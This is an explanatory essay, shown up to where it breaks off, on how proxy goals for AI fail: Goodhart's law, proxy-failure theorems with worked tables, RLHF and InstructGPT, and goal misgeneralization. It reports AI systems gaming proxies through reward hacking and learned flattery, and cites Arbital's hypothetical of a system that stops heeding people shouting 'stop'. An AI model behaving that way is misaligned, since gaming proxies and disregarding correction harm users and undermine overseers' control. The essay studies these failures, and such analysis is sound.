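# Specifying Human Values for AI to Optimise: How Proxies Fail and How Fast Values Can Be Learned

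## Giving a machine human values as a goal

Specifying human values for an artificial intelligence means turning what people care about into a goal that a machine can work towards. Nobody has written such a goal down in full, so designers give the machine something simpler, such as a score or a collection of human ratings, and hope that pursuing it will also serve the values behind it. It often does, but a system can also get steadily better at its goal while making things worse. Much research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) concerns how that happens and what to do about it. Schools, hospitals and central banks had the same problem long before AI developers did.

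### Optimisation and goal functions

Optimising means searching the available options for one that scores well. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025), a paper on the social side effects of optimisation, lists the standard parts of an optimisation problem: variables that the search may change, constraints that rule out some solutions, and an objective function, or goal function, that assigns a number to each remaining solution. Anything left out of both the function and the constraints has no influence on the result.

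The essay *The ground of optimization* gives the simple example of a program that finds the square root of two by looking for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The program starts with a guess of 1, computes the slope of the function at that point (−4), and moves the guess slightly downhill. With a step size of 0.001, the guess goes from 1 to 1.004. The program repeats this until the slope is almost zero, when x is very close to 1.41421. This method is called gradient descent, and developers train neural networks in much the same way, with billions of variables instead of one.

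The essay compares the program to a nail factory. Engineers can score the factory by its output of nails relative to the cost of its inputs, then adjust the factory as the program adjusted x. But the factory's score leaves out injuries, noise and whether the nails bend, whereas the function (x² − 2)² captures everything anyone wanted from the calculation.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores. It increases with more search, more training or a more capable system.

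It also matters what is doing the optimising. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which someone optimised a thing from the goal, if any, that the thing itself optimises for. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it produces may or may not be one.

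### Why designers use proxies

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes the state of the world as a list of features with numerical values, such as each person's well-being and the amount of beauty. True utility is how good a state of the world is by the values people hold, and it can depend on every feature. Usually nobody can measure it or write it down in full. A proxy is a simpler goal or measure that someone optimises in its place, such as test scores for education or GDP for welfare.

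Proxies simplify in different ways. A subset proxy leaves out some of the features that true utility depends on. Step count, for example, leaves out most of what makes a person healthy. A trade-off proxy includes every relevant feature but weights them wrongly. If true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, a designer might use x + y. A designer may also measure something else altogether because it tends to correlate with true utility.

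That last substitution can be hard to notice. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in patients' medical records that best predicted a future stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records contained billing codes for strokes rather than a direct measure of who had one. A patient gets such a code only by seeing a doctor and having the right tests, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot.

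Proxies are still useful. As Neth points out, they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure, and Thomas and Uminsky, who are critical of metrics, still want to keep them as a check on hunches. Problems arise when people optimise a proxy too hard. In one of Neth's examples, a university department counts publications as a proxy for good research. At first the count and the research improve together. But time is limited and the count doesn't measure originality, so the department eventually publishes many variations of the same paper. Proxy failure occurs when increasing the proxy eventually reduces true utility. It does not happen with every proxy, and the formal conditions for it need their own section.

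### Goodhart's law and King Midas

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting a target for a monetary measure that had a stable relationship with it. Thomas and Uminsky report that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became the target. Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, remarked on this in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, the paper was the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

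The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart called the original "a throwaway line in a speech". It was an observation about monetary policy, and it did not explain when a measure will fail or how badly.

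*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example of this mechanism. Suppose that sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and births a year or so after that. A government that wants slower population growth then restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. This happens without anyone cheating, because the correlation depended on how people behaved before the restriction.

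People sometimes game the number they are judged by. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department, and some kept patients queuing in ambulances outside. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly, according to Thomas and Uminsky.

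A machine can produce a bad result even when nobody reacts to the target, and the warning about this is much older than Goodhart. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and found that he could not eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas's wish was a subset proxy because it covered gold but left out food.

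### From values to behaviour

Getting a machine to act on human values takes several steps, and each can introduce an error. Someone first states the values as a goal, such as "be helpful and do no harm". A designer then turns the stated goal into a proxy that a computer can calculate. Training on the proxy produces a system with some goal of its own.

Human values are difficult to state as a goal. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that some did not define value alignment, and that the definitions in the others were diverse and often shallow. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that people could specify their own preferences given enough time, but that with almost no time they are uncertain which specification is right. It may be too optimistic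 about what people could do with more time. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function to report, since experiments keep finding inconsistencies in how people choose. If they are right, people would need the extra time to work out their values as well as to write them down.

The next error arises when the goal a designer implements differs from the one they have in mind. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls the intended goal the ideal specification and the implemented one the design specification, terms it takes from Ortega and Maini. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the gap between them to the gaps in a legal contract. Drafters cannot think of every contingency, careful drafting costs money, and no court could verify some terms. Designers of goals face the first two limits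 as well, but instead of the third, they want some things that they do not yet know how to make a system learn. They also often expect to revise the goal later, just as parties to a contract often expect to renegotiate.

Even if the proxy is faultless, the trained system may end up pursuing something else. Maier and colleagues list three sources of error: the network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the training data are only a finite sample of the situations the system will meet, and the search stops before reaching the best available answer.

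*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how far off the result can be. Shah and colleagues took an agent that other researchers had trained in a simulated 3D world, with a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. The order changed from one round to the next, but during training a bot always visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following this bot despite repeated negative rewards, which it could observe. It still steered skilfully around obstacles. For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. Getting stuck is the milder failure, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while one that competently follows the wrong bot scores far below zero.

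The reward in this experiment was correct throughout. When Shah and colleagues say that an agent "pursues" a goal, they mean that its behaviour fits the goal, whether or not the network represents or desires it. In another of their test worlds, an agent trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and training on longer episodes fixed this. So more varied training can fix some of these errors, if the designers think of the right variation.

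Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" to mean closing the gap between the programmers' intentions and the training objective, and "inner alignment" to mean closing the gap between that objective and the goal of a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Success at one does not make up for failure at the other. For example, if the training objective is a bad proxy, a system that has learned it perfectly will pursue it more faithfully than one that has learned it poorly.

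### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable, involves every step of this chain. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, with people picking the best of four responses. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

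The researchers hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict human preference. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high scores more likely.

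Training goes through enormous numbers of responses, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that collecting human judgements on them in real time would be too expensive. Developers therefore use a reward model to score the responses instead.

To get from rankings to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as a standard part of the method. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

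1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If one option scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a labeller will choose it is 73%. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If half the labellers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting scores are equal, as they would be if nobody had a preference.

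The reward model worked well as a proxy. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate.

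Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure for training InstructGPT aligned it to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to broader human values. The reward model was another source of error, because they estimated it from a limited set of rankings. Shah and colleagues count InstructGPT among their examples of systems that learned an unintended goal. It was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but its behaviour fitted the goal of being informative, even when that did harm. Developers can also over-optimise, which means training or searching past the point where a higher proxy score still means a better result.

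Developers still use the method, but as one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says this process also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums. Developers still rely on learned proxies for qualities that people find hard to put into words, which Lambert describes as the method's original purpose.

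Value learning is any process by which an AI system infers what people value instead of being told. One form is fitting a reward model to comparisons. Another is inferring values from how people behave, which has its own problems.

### Three separate questions

Neth argues that proxy failure matters more for AI than for a university department because developers apply a lot of optimisation pressure and a single system may operate across the whole planet. The level of concern this warrants depends partly on when pursuing a proxy does harm. Pursuing many targets does no harm, so a useful answer has to state the conditions under which harm occurs and then check them against trained systems.

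How often proxies fail is a separate question from whether people must understand their values before a system optimises for them. Someone could think that proxies fail often and still expect a system that accepts correction to start from a poor goal and improve, while someone who thinks failure is rare but irreversible could want the understanding first. If understanding does have to come first, or at least keep pace with optimisation, we still need to work out what learning values more slowly would involve: who would do the reflecting, what they would do with the extra time, and what would be lost by the delay.

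## Why a goal that leaves something out turns harmful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a goal could include nearly everything people value and still produce a future worth almost nothing. In his best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends without doing either. A mind that valued discoveries but not conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky was not sure that such a mind is possible.

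"A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky wrote, though he added that only some omissions would do this. He argued that the human taste for novelty is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence, so even a very intelligent system might not see endless repetition as pointless. Most systems that maximise something would look for new options only while doing so helped them maximise it, and then repeat the best one they had found.

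These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky wrote that the full argument ran through three quarters of his earlier blog posts. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind the claim and found nothing airtight. The examples also don't explain why omitting a value should be so destructive, since a goal that omits novelty is indifferent to novelty, not opposed to it.

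### Features that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, attribute the harm to competition for resources. In their model, people want more of every feature of the world, so true utility rises with each one. A cost function also rises with each feature, and feasible states must keep the cost within a fixed limit, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lower bound.

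The designer gives an AI system a proxy that covers only a subset of the features and rises as any of those features increases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the other features "unmentioned". The system then changes the world step by step, by any route that stays within the cost limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the features' squares at 100. The best feasible state therefore has 5 of each feature, for a total utility of 20.

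Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimises, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern with every other pair of features. If no feature can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two features, for a total of about 14.1.

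### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. Their proof starts by assuming the opposite, that the system has reached the highest possible proxy score while some unmentioned feature, say diversity, is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower diversity by a small amount. The proxy does not depend on diversity, so the score stays the same.
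2. The cost of the state has now gone down, because cost rises and falls with every feature. There is some room below the limit.
3. Use that room to raise a feature that the proxy does cover, such as revenue. A small enough increase stays within the limit, because cost changes smoothly and does not jump.
4. The proxy score is now higher than before. But the system was supposed to have reached the highest possible score already, which is a contradiction.

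The same argument applies to every feature the goal doesn't mention, so all of them must be at their minimum. The system will minimise diversity if diversity uses resources that would raise the score when used elsewhere, even if the system has no hostility towards it.

The proof depends on that assumption. If an unmentioned feature used no shared resources, lowering it would free nothing, and the proof would fail at step 2. The proof would also fail if the feature reduced the resources needed to increase a measured one. A factory that maximises output has a reason to keep its workers healthy if healthy workers produce more, at least until spending more on their health would add less output than spending the money elsewhere.

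The proof makes no assumption about true utility, so Neth extends it to proxies that merely correlate with what people value. Suppose that people care only about x, and a designer maximises y because the two have usually risen together. If x and y draw on the same budget, maximising y drives x to its minimum. This is one explanation for why the kind of correlation Goodhart described can break down under pressure.

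However, falling to the minimum is not always bad. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising the proxy removes all of x. This does no harm, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and takes up the same share of the limit, so the best possible state has no x either.

### A worked example

For a harmful case, Neth takes two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. Neither can go below zero. True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if

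2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Under this limit, each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state is therefore an even split, with x and y both at about 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. Suppose beauty, y, is hard to measure, so a designer uses x alone as the proxy, and the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3. This uses 8 + 8 = 16 of the budget and leaves 4. The table follows a system that first uses up the spare budget and then lowers beauty to keep raising x.

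| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y reduced to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y reduced to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y reduced to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while true utility rises at first, returns to its starting level and then keeps falling. Each further reduction in y adds less to x. Reducing y from 3 to 2 adds about 0.42 to x, but reducing it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08. Someone who cared about both features would have stopped before reducing y from 3 to 2, but each further reduction still raises the proxy.

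If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2 instead, true utility begins at 4. The system first uses up the spare budget, which raises x to 4 and true utility to 6. It then trades away beauty as before and ends at the same corner, where true utility is 4.25, slightly higher than at the start but well below the peak of 6. The same goal, pursued equally hard under the same limit, can therefore leave the world better or worse off depending on where it starts.

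### When the minimum is harmful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that reach at least a given level of true utility and stay within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness requires this set to be closed and bounded for every level of true utility. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without exceeding the cost limit or dropping below the given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds when each feature matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it there already is.

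They then prove that Compactness holds exactly when every subset proxy can be made arbitrarily harmful by setting the lower bound of an unmentioned feature low enough. The example of happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −100 instead of stopping at zero, maximising x would push beauty down to −100, and true utility would end at about −95.7. Losing those extra 100 units of beauty would raise x by about 0.07.

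The first of Neth's two objections is that the condition is too weak to show that anything bad will happen. The theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be. The world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 satisfies Compactness and still ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Neth's other objection is that Compactness is too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If true utility can never go below some level, every feasible state reaches that level. Feasible states include ones with less and less of every feature, without end, so the set of feasible states is unbounded and Compactness fails. But proxies can surely fail even when there is such a limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. This function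 violates Compactness, yet maximising x still leads from x = 3 and y = 3 to the same worse corner, lowering true utility from about 0.998 to 0.986.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum, so it can reach none of these states. The happiness and beauty example meets this condition because its best state has 3.32 of beauty. Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing features to parties bargaining over a fixed sum. A proxy represents only some of the parties, and a good settlement would rarely leave all the others with nothing.

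Missing the best possible state is a minor fault, since almost everything anyone does misses it. Actual Balance is a stronger condition on the world's current state. It requires that some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than doing nothing. In the happiness and beauty example, a state with no beauty has a true utility of at most 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for a world that starts with some beauty and a true utility above 4.25, such as the one at 6, and fails for the one at 4.

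These conditions also require less precise information about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. Compactness depends on more than the ranking, as the switch to a utility between 0 and 1 shows.

Neth's argument depends mainly on Actual Balance, the premise that any world without some unmentioned feature would be worse than the present one. This is close to the conclusion, so granting it leaves very little to prove. Neth defends the premise by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. It seems plausible for a goal that covers a whole society, where a proxy would leave out many things that people already have and would hate to lose. It is less plausible for a narrow task that starts from a bad position. For example, a village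 without clean water might gain from maximising its water supply even if it neglected everything else that shares the budget.

### How much is lost

Neth defines two measures of the damage. One, ideal proxy loss, is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40 using the unrounded values. Discovering the true utility function and maximising it would therefore be better than relying on the proxy if doing so used up less than 2.40 in utility.

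Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting point minus the value of the same final state. For the world that starts at x = 3 and y = 3, it is 6 − 4.25 = 1.75. For the world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2, it is 4 − 4.25 = −0.25, a small gain.

Both figures are far from the total loss of value that Yudkowsky says is possible. The world still has 64% of the best achievable true utility at the end, because the features are added together and happiness can make up for some of the missing beauty. If true utility were x multiplied by y, it would rise from 9 to 10.75 along the same path, then fall to 8, 4.17 and finally 0. Competition for resources explains why an omitted feature disappears, but how much value is lost with it depends on how the features combine. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that experience and novelty work like factors in a product, so that nothing else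 is worth much without them.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the future could be, treats the future's value as a product of many factors. It argues that a single moral mistake could lose most of that value, even in a world of abundance where people are free and happy. Such a society might, for example, mistreat huge numbers of conscious digital beings. Small shortfalls also compound. A future that scored 90% on each of ten factors would achieve only about 35% of the best possible value.

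The essay mostly compares futures with the best one humanity could feasibly reach, as ideal proxy loss does. A future at 35% of that level might still be far better than the present, in which case its actual proxy loss would be negative. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, but someone can believe that almost any imperfect goal would lose most of the possible value without believing that it would leave people worse off than they are now.

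### The short run and uncertainty

These results describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes or what happens on the way. In the worked example, true utility rose at first because the system used up the spare budget before reducing beauty. But the model does not require that order. A system could cut beauty to zero straight away, which would drop true utility from 6 to 3, and then raise happiness until it reached 4.25. Or it could raise true utility for a very long time before any harm appeared. As Neth says, results about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the optimiser moves. The model also keeps the proxy fixed, so it does not describe a designer who changes the goal or stops the system in time.

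The model contains no uncertainty either. Neth sketches a way to add it by letting each number stand for the expected amount of a feature instead of the actual amount. The proof still works, but this version cannot represent people who care how features are combined. A policy that gives everyone a moderate amount of both health and freedom can have the same expected amounts as a gamble between a lot of both and none of either, yet many people would prefer one to the other. The model also leaves out other people's reactions and outside events, which could add to the damage or stop the system from reaching the minimum.

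The model also doesn't allow for a system that has partly absorbed what people want. Wang and Huang (2026) study such a system in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. It divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, but its evaluation covers only some of them. The score drives part of its behaviour, and the designer's real objective drives the rest. They prove that the system puts too little effort into the kinds that nobody measures. The idea goes back to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees shift their effort towards tasks an employer can measure.

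A simple case suggests how much this mixture matters. Suppose two kinds of quality are equally important, each grows with the square root of the effort put into it, and the score covers only one, at its proper weight. A system driven half by the score and half by the real objective puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, and total quality is about 5% lower than with an even split. A system driven by the score alone puts no effort into the unmeasured quality, and the total is 29% lower than with an even split. Even partial success at teaching a system the real goal can therefore prevent much of the loss.

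### Naming every feature is not enough

Even if a proxy included every feature, which would be a great achievement, its weights could still be wrong. In one of Wang and Huang's examples, the people who rate a chatbot's answers struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake. The resulting score may include accuracy but gives it too little weight relative to pleasing the user, so the chatbot learns to flatter.

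Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be when a proxy's only mistake is how it weights features. They consider trade-off proxies that, like true utility, always count more of each feature as better, and so can differ from true utility only in how much of one feature counts as worth giving up for another. They also assume that the set of feasible combinations of features is bounded.

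Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, which is the set of states where increasing any feature requires reducing another or leaving the feasible set. For any given level of true utility, some trade-off proxy will push true utility to that level or lower as optimisation pressure grows without limit, if and only if at least one state on the frontier has true utility at or below that level.

One half of the proof is simple. A proxy that rewards more of everything can reach its highest score only on the frontier, because anywhere else the score could still rise. If every state on the frontier is good, the state with the highest score must be good too.

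The other half concerns the worst state on the frontier. No feasible state has at least as much of every feature and more of some feature than this one. Cross and colleagues show that one can therefore always build a smooth scoring rule that rewards every feature but gives this state the single highest score of any feasible state. In two dimensions, this is like drawing a downward-sloping curve that touches the feasible region at this state and lies outside it everywhere else. All states on the curve have the same score, and those beyond it score higher but are not feasible.

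They illustrate this with an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction as good. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. The frontier of possible outcomes runs from a few excellent meals to a great many terrible ones, and each point on it is optimal under some proxy for how to trade one good against the other. One such proxy leads the system to give up satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as it can, even though the owner told it about everything that mattered and the measurements were correct.

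The proof shows that bad trade-off proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues state that this does not make them likely. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Neth's happiness and beauty example gives some idea of how wrong the weights have to be. Its frontier is the curve between the two corners, which are the worst points on it, with a true utility of 4.25. The correct proxy gives x and y equal weight. The next table shows where a system ends up if the designer gives x too much weight.

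| Weight on x compared with y | Final x | Final y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 to 1 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 to 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 to 1 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A designer who gives happiness twice its proper weight loses less than 3% of the achievable value. The outcome is as bad as leaving beauty out altogether only when the weights reach a ratio of 19 to 1 or more. Weighting errors do so little harm here because the limit is curved, so each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. With a straight limit, such as x + y ≤ 5, even a slightly larger weight on x would lead the system to put everything into x.

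Cross and colleagues also stress that the shape of the feasible region matters. For a trade-off proxy to produce the worst feasible state, the region must contain a point where no other feasible state is higher on every feature and none is lower on every feature. A diamond-shaped region can have such a point, but they call this "not terribly natural". Some regions allow no harmful trade-off proxies, but these are just as unusual.

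People also differ in the trade-offs they would make. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of blissful experiences cut off from reality, or with endless repetition of the best experience. Yudkowsky counts either future as the loss of nearly everything. If any small difference in values were disastrous under heavy optimisation, most people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be much better than that by one another's standards, although he leaves open how far this is true.

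The researcher Katja Grace makes a related objection in *but exactly how complex and fragile*. She points out that the usual illustrations involve a writer who forgets some value entirely, which is like describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A system that learned about faces from many examples would rarely make that mistake, and the faces it produced would look mostly right. She expects learned values to have similarly minor flaws and to lose much less than the thought experiments suggest, especially if people can keep correcting them.

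The two tables give her some support, since dropping a feature does far more harm than misjudging its weight by a factor of two, at least where the limit is curved and the features add up. But she assumes that a learned goal is slightly wrong in most places rather than badly wrong in a few. One reply to her post was that any maximiser would look for the "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them.

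## How strong optimisation finds small errors

A maximiser can find bugs in its goal without looking for them. When scores are imperfect, the highest-scoring option tends to be overrated, because an error in an option's favour helps it rank first. Searching through more options usually makes the error in the top score larger.

### From auctions to AI systems

Auction theorists call one version of this the winner's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bid includes a random error and is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The bids are right on average, but the winner has probably overbid.

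The same thing happens to one person choosing among several options. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each value with a random error of mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount even though none of the estimates is biased. With ten such options the expected disappointment is about 1.54, and with a thousand about 3.24. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 when they corrected some of their figures.

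The analyst in this example loses nothing, because all three options were equally good. The curse causes real losses when some options are harder to judge than others. Arbital's example has five options worth $10 each, with a typical error of $2 in the estimates, and five that would lose $20 each, with a typical error of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the bad options about 90% of the time.

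Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst pulls each estimate towards what seemed likely beforehand, and pulls the noisiest ones furthest. In the example, this would remove most of the bad options' advantage. But the analyst has to know how noisy each estimate is. Arbital warns that if these judgements contain a large mistake somewhere, a wide enough search can be expected to find it.

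Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. Suppose people try to convey their true values, V, to a powerful AI system, and it ends up with a goal U. Even if U is right on average, the options with the highest U will tend to be ones where U is higher than V. A more capable system searches more options, so it can find smaller flaws in U.

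Designers could tell the system that U is only an estimate, so that it keeps learning, but according to Arbital, the definition of what it should estimate can also be wrong. For example, designers might define human values in terms of human brains. At first the system is unsure what this implies, so it treats a person shouting "stop" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, under the definition, the best outcome is to feed people heroin. It then has nothing left to learn from the shouting, so its uncertainty no longer protects people.

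Arbital also says that nobody has convincingly spelled out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. The researcher Scott Garrabrant gave an example where it does little harm. If the goal and the proxy are positively correlated and together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then picking the option with the highest proxy score still gives the highest expected value of the goal, though that expected value is lower than the score suggests.

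### Four ways a proxy can break down

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four kinds, following Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The post illustrates all four with basketball, using height as a proxy for ability.

Regressional Goodhart is the optimiser's curse again, because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but the post gives the best player's height as only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four types because the option with the highest proxy score is still the best guess.

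In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur only in circumstances unlike those where people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond one's data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

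Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy but the proxy does not cause the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall, and take up basketball. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for reward models, in which longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length would then make answers longer without improving them.

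Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height, just as hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances to meet a target.

These kinds of error often occur together but have different remedies. A more accurate proxy reduces regressional error, avoiding extreme scores helps against extremal error, and checking cause and effect helps against causal error. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret from people who might game it, but says this is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary.

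Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. This collapse can be harmless, as Garrabrant's example with the normal distribution shows.

### A rare answer with the highest score

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives a small example in which the harm is easy to calculate. A language model can give three answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to reward, such as a confident tone.

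| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The rare answer has the highest reward and the lowest quality, but the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Across all the model's outputs before training, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, so someone who tested the reward on typical answers would have good reason to trust it.

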